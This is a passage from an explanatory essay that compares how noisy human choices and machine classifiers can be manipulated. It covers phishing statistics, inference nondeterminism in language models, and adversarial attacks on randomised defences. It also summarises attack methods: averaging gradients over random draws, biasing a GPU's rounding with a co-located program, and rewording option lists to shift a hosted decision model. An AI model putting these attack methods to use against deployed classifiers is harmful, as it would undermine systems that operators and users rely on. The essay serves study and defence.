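A swindler can also move on to somebody else. As far as the swindler can tell, each new stranger has a 10% chance of yielding, so if ten strangers each hear the pitch once, the chance that at least one yields is 65%. This is true whether everyone has a 0.1 probability of yielding, half of them never yield, or one in ten always yields. Stable resistance protects the people who have it, but it does not stop a swindler who needs just one victim and will accept anyone. If the fake password notice, the least successful email in San Diego, were sent to a hundred randomly chosen employees, at least one would fall for it about 84% of the time.

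However, the targets can warn each other. For *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) sent one fake phishing email to each of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology firm. In 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group, somebody reported the message before anybody clicked. If the security team deletes a reported message from everyone's inbox, one alert employee protects the rest. The number of targets then matters less than how quickly someone reports the message.

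A group's total can be predictable even when its members' choices are not, as in the earlier example of a million voters. If 10,000 people each independently choose an option with probability 0.6, the standard deviation of the share who choose it is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) = 0.0049

or about half a percentage point.

The message about a fake change to the vacation policy shows how predictable a group of real people can be. It went to about 3,600 employees in each of the five groups, and the training made little difference to how many clicked. The groups' click rates ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, which is what chance alone would produce. An attacker who had seen one group's result could have forecast the others to within a couple of points without knowing who would click.

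These groups received the same emails in the same workplace, so anything that affected them all at once would not show up as a difference between them. Such shared influences are the main reason a crowd can be unpredictable. If the correlation between any two people's choices is just 0.01, perhaps because they all read the same news, the standard deviation for the 10,000 people rises from 0.5 to about 4.9 percentage points, and adding more people hardly reduces it. A campaign that has measured its effect precisely in a trial could still get a result far from the one it expected if a scandal breaks the day before the vote.

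### Acts that can't be undone and decisions that must last

Some actions need to happen only once to cause harm, such as a bank transfer to a criminal, a click that installs malicious software, or a remark that gives away a secret. In these cases a persistent influencer keeps any success and can try again after a failure, so randomness in the target's choices works entirely in the influencer's favour.

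Noise works against influencers who need a decision to last, such as a gym that wants its members to keep paying or a doctor who wants patients to keep taking a drug. If every gym member has an independent 10% chance of cancelling each month, about 65% will have left after ten months, just as a fraudster with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will succeed with about 65% of people within ten attempts.

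If the gym keeps inviting former members back and 10% of them accept each month, about half of the people it has ever signed up will be members at any given time. It could raise that share to 83% by reducing cancellations from 10% to 2% a month, for instance by making people cancel in person. An influencer who can't make people choose consistently may therefore still be able to make their choices hard to reverse.

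Targets can also use repetition to protect themselves, by insisting that an agreement counts only if they say yes again a week later. The table shows how many people ten attempts would persuade with and without this rule, assuming that each answer is independent apart from the stable differences between people.

| Who yields | Reached by ten attempts (%) | With a second yes each time (%) |
|---|---|---|
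| Everyone, with probability 0.1 | 65 | 10 |
| Half of people, with probability 0.2 | 45 | 17 |
| One person in ten, always | 10 | 10 |

A cooling-off period, which lets a customer cancel a doorstep sale within a few days, protects people who might agree to the purchase at one time and refuse it at another. It doesn't help someone whom the salesman would persuade every time.

The second decision also has to come long enough after the first for the person to see the matter afresh. In Lain and colleagues' study, employees clicked on fewer than 6% of the emails, but 73% of those clicks led to a dangerous action, such as typing in a password. A page that asks for a password gives people another chance to stop, but most who had just accepted the email as genuine still believed it.

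An election has features of both cases. A voter can keep changing their mind for months, but the vote is final. A campaign that persuades someone in March gains nothing if they have changed their mind back by polling day, so its chance of success doesn't grow with each attempt as a fraudster's does. But if voters can post their ballots early, the campaign can ask its supporters to vote on a day when they happen to feel convinced.

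## How far fixed-weight classifiers differ

Repeating an attack on a fixed-weight classifier gains nothing, because the classifier gives the same output every time it is shown the same doctored picture. In the formula for repeated attempts, *p* is therefore either 0 or 1 for any given picture.

A fixed-weight classifier gives the same output each time if the same computation runs in the same way on the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test that multiplied the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times on a graphics processor. All the results were identical to the last digit, and this operation makes up most of a neural network's computation. But in practice, the computation, the input or the model often changes between attempts.

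### Sampling and busy servers

Language models usually pick their words at random. At each step the model scores every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a version of the logit formula for many options, then draws one token. A setting called the *temperature* corresponds to the noise scale. An operator can set it to zero, so that the software always takes the token with the highest score, whereas nobody can remove the noise from a person's choices. The draws also come from a pseudo-random generator, so anyone who fixes its starting value can reproduce them.

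Even at temperature zero, hosted models give varying answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

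The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. On a shared server, the order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on how many other people are using it.

The variation has a definite cause, but it looks like chance to a user, who can't see the other requests. On the unmeasured-causes view, variation in human choices also has definite causes. The researchers found the cause here and removed it by making the order of additions independent of the number of requests. All thousand answers were then identical, although a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes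 how its developers built the method into widely used server software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that the lack of exact reproducibility in large models is a solvable engineering problem and not a fundamental limit.

Rounding matters most when the options are close, much as people waver most when the value gap is small. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models alongside varying numbers of other requests and recorded the probability of each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The shape of the logistic curve partly explains this. A disturbance of 0.1 in the log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 by about 2.5 percentage points, but moves a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1.

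An attacker may be able to exploit this kind of noise by influencing its cause. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied a simple classifier that adds up a thousand products and compares the total with a threshold. Reordering the additions could change the label only if the total was within a few billionths of the threshold. They then ran a second program on the same processor and tuned the size of its calculations so that the reordering favoured one label. For inputs close enough to the threshold, the classifier gave that label at least 82.7% of the time, with no change to the input.

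### Two audits of repeated requests

In 2026 two teams sent identical requests to commercial *decision models*, which return a probability for each listed answer instead of writing text.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested fourteen fixed-weight classifiers. They gave each model short profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked it to answer a 68-item workplace survey as each person would. They later resent twenty of the profiles. Six models returned identical probabilities, and four changed them only in the second decimal place. The other four varied more, but still repeated 89% to 95% of their answers after rounding to a point on the survey scale. In Park and colleagues' study, which used a different survey, people repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks.

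*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) examines one of the four variable models, Jev 1.13, in more depth. The researchers asked it to sort short texts, such as bank customers' messages, into categories. For 39.5% of items, three identical requests did not all return the same probabilities.

That figure overstates how erratic the model was, because Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places and a change from 0.70 to 0.71 counts as a disagreement. The option with the highest probability changed between identical requests only about 1% of the time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that 5% of Jev's survey answers changed, probably because they rounded an average to the nearest scale point, so a tiny shift near a halfway mark could change the answer.

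How much a model's results vary depends on how it is run as well as on its weights. Kev 4B was one of the models whose hosted version gave results that varied in the second decimal, but Rajput and colleagues measured no variation when they ran it on their own machine.

The list of options affected Jev more than chance did. Adding one irrelevant or similar option changed its top choice in 5% to 6% of the banking items, and adding a paraphrase of the strongest wrong answer changed it in 15%. On items where Jev's probability was split between two answers, it gave the right one an average probability of 0.656 before the paraphrase was added and 0.640 afterwards, while Luce's axiom predicts a drop to about 0.49. Someone who writes the list of options can therefore influence this model systematically, much as they can influence a person.

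### New photographs and different models

An attacker who alters a physical object, such as a road sign, can't control the exact input, because the distance, angle and light differ in every photograph. Even if the classifier's response to each photograph is deterministic, the attack still has a success rate between 0 and 1.

Attacks are also less reliable against a model other than the one they were made for. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner discuss a classifier that its designers had protected by changing how it encodes pixels. Adversarial examples made for another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while Athalye and colleagues' direct attack reduced it to 30%. Similarly, Dezfouli and colleagues' steering programs lost most of their effect on a different kind of chooser from the one they had trained on.

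### Adding randomness on purpose

Many engineers have tried to protect classifiers by making them inconsistent. These defences usually work only until someone designs an attack that accounts for the randomness, which suggests that inconsistency does not protect people from manipulation either.

An attacker who has the classifier's weights normally starts by calculating the *gradient*, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score of the wrong label. They then move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises that score. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, keeping the total change too small to notice. Some defences randomly resize the picture or switch off random parts of the network. The gradient then differs on each run, so any one step may go the wrong way.

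To get around this, the attacker runs the classifier several times at each step, with fresh random draws, and follows the mean of the gradients. Errors specific to one draw cancel, leaving the direction that makes the wrong label more likely across draws in general. The finished picture should then also work on draws the attacker has never seen. This technique is called *expectation over transformation*.

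Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless, some of them through randomness, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the randomised defences resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over many more random settings "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random settings and brought accuracy down to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

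That is much stronger evidence of a choice probability near 1 than Mosteller and Nogee's fourteen acceptances out of fourteen, because it comes from about a thousand pictures. The classifier's response was random in principle, but the attacker had made the value gap so large that the randomness no longer showed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that a huge number of possible random settings need not make a defence stronger, since a picture that fools the classifier under a moderate number of them often fools it under the rest.

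Researchers still propose such defences, and averaging is now a standard test of them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024, revised 2025), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested a classifier that combines noisy copies of each picture at several resolutions. Its accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on one standard set of small photographs and from 48% to 14% on another. Averaging caused only part of the drop. On the first set, a longer ordinary attack lowered accuracy to 54%, building the attack on a simplified copy of the classifier lowered it to 33%, and averaging lowered it to 28%. Further refinements, including more averaging, brought it to 11%.

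Results from 2026 are mixed. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that an attacker who sees only the output scores and averages them still succeeds about 70% to 80% of the time against older noise-based defences. The paper's own defence, which rescales the scores at random, lowered the attacker's success rate by at least around 45%. But it multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, which doesn't change which one is highest. The defence therefore makes it harder to find a picture that fools the classifier, but any such picture works every time. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes another randomised defence and reports that averaging over eight random views removed most of its advantage.

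A defence can still work when an attacker averages its responses if it misleads the attacker in a consistent direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes this argument for its own deterministic defence. Averaging removes random error, just as a campaign's vote total evens out the chance variation in single votes, but it can't correct a steady bias.

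### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that turns noise into a guarantee of robustness. The method runs any classifier on many copies of a picture, each with fresh random noise added to every pixel, and outputs the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the second most common one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the final label can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

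R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. R measures the size of an alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An alteration of that size could change a hundred pixel values by about 16 brightness levels out of 255. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, it would change each value by less than half a level, so the guarantee covers only small alterations.

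The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the known probabilities. Suppose all we know is that the classifier labels noisy copies correctly 90% of the time. Among all classifiers with that record, the easiest to fool by moving the picture in a given direction is one with a straight boundary lying squarely across that direction. After an alteration of size *d*, even this classifier still gives the original label with probability

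Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ)

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. When *d* reaches 0.64, the probability is exactly one half, and the majority can change.

This is a random utility model with normally distributed noise. If there are two possible labels that start at 90% and 10%, the original label has an advantage of 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, and an alteration of size *d* can reduce that advantage by at most *d*/σ. Smoothing therefore limits G, the widest gap an influencer can create, which the control-limit formula depends on. The table gives the resulting limits for σ = 0.5 and these starting probabilities.

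| Size of alteration | One noisy answer is wrong, at most (%) | Majority of 101 noisy answers is wrong, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | under 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 22 | under 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 76 | over 99.9 |

Voting removes the randomness instead of relying on it. Below 0.64 this helps the defender, but beyond that point it can help the attacker, because a picture that fools the classifier 76% of the time almost always fools the majority. The same is true of a person who considers an offer on three separate days and follows the majority of their own answers. If each day they have an independent 10% chance of accepting, they end up accepting 2.8% of the time. If the seller has raised the daily chance to 60%, the rule raises the final chance to 65%.

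In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and provably stable against alterations of size 0.5 for 49% of pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Checking one picture required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds. More noise covers larger alterations but makes pictures harder to recognise, so the share of pictures with correct, guaranteed labels fell to 12% for alterations of size 3. Because the method estimates pA from samples, it allows a 0.1% chance that a given guarantee is false.

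The formula is still in use. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) builds on it and notes that it works with any classifier without modification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to computer network traffic and measured more resistance to a set of known attacks than the method guarantees. However, *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a rival method without randomness, reports that smoothing still needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per picture, and argues that even a 0.1% rate of false guarantees is too high where security is critical.

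### What this implies about noisy people

The broken defences gave varying answers, but a small, well-chosen alteration could still move the average answer from almost always right to almost always wrong. Smoothing, by contrast, limits how far any alteration of a given size can move the average. Randomness alone therefore does not protect machines or people. Someone whose choices vary randomly is still easy to manipulate if a small change in the offer greatly changes their usual answer.

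People's average responses can change very quickly. In Vancouver, for example, nearly everyone took the card that the magician left in view a fraction of a second longer than the rest.

Where the noise enters also matters. The proof for smoothing depends on adding noise to the picture itself, in the same units as the attacker's changes. If a classifier instead adds noise of size 1 to its final score, and changing a single pixel moves that score from −10 to +10, the change will almost certainly reverse its answer. Drugowitsch and colleagues traced most of people's errors to the stage at which they combine evidence, which comes after sensory processing. Noise at that stage can't guarantee that a small change in wording will have a small effect.

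There is also no agreed way to measure the size of a change in wording. Inserting "not" in a contract adds three letters but can reverse its meaning. And a swindler, unlike the attacker in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, doesn't need to keep the changes small.

### Practising on a machine and on a person

The attacks on randomised classifiers work because the attacker can repeat the same question as often as they like. *Random Logit Scaling* tested attacks that averaged ten answers at each of 1,000 steps, which took 10,000 requests per picture. Rajput and colleagues made 284,463 requests to Jev for $6.79. Tversky, by contrast, needed five weekly sessions to get twenty answers per pair of gambles from each student. A swindler who wanted to average out a victim's moods would have to make many failed pitches to the same person, who could walk away or call the police after the first.

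A classifier also keeps no memory of earlier attacks. After their main run, Rajput and colleagues sent Jev the basic questions again and found no drift in its answers. Repeated questioning changes people. For instance, they may become more consistent with practice or easier to fool after one mistake. Testing a manipulation on a person therefore changes that person, which can make the next attempt easier or harder and means that no one can repeat the experiment exactly.

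Someone who has a classifier's weights can practise on a perfect copy in private and use only the finished image on the real system. Models of people are much less accurate copies. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a program to steer players in a simple game, using a model of how people in general play it, and the program was less successful with real players than with the model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to imitate particular employees from eleven facts about each, such as age, job and education. The probabilities from all fourteen decision models predicted each employee's actual answers less accurately than other employees' answer frequencies did.

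The eleven facts partly explain the poor result, since even a statistical model that the researchers fitted to real employees' answers beat the frequencies by only 1.0%. Park and colleagues' simulations, which used interviews and earlier survey responses, came much closer to the people they imitated. So how well someone can rehearse on a simulated person depends on how much they know about the real one.

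If a million phones run the same classifier in the same way, a picture that fools one of them fools them all. People differ, so a trick that worked on one person may fail on the next. Even the most effective fake email in the San Diego study fooled only about 31% of the employees who received it.
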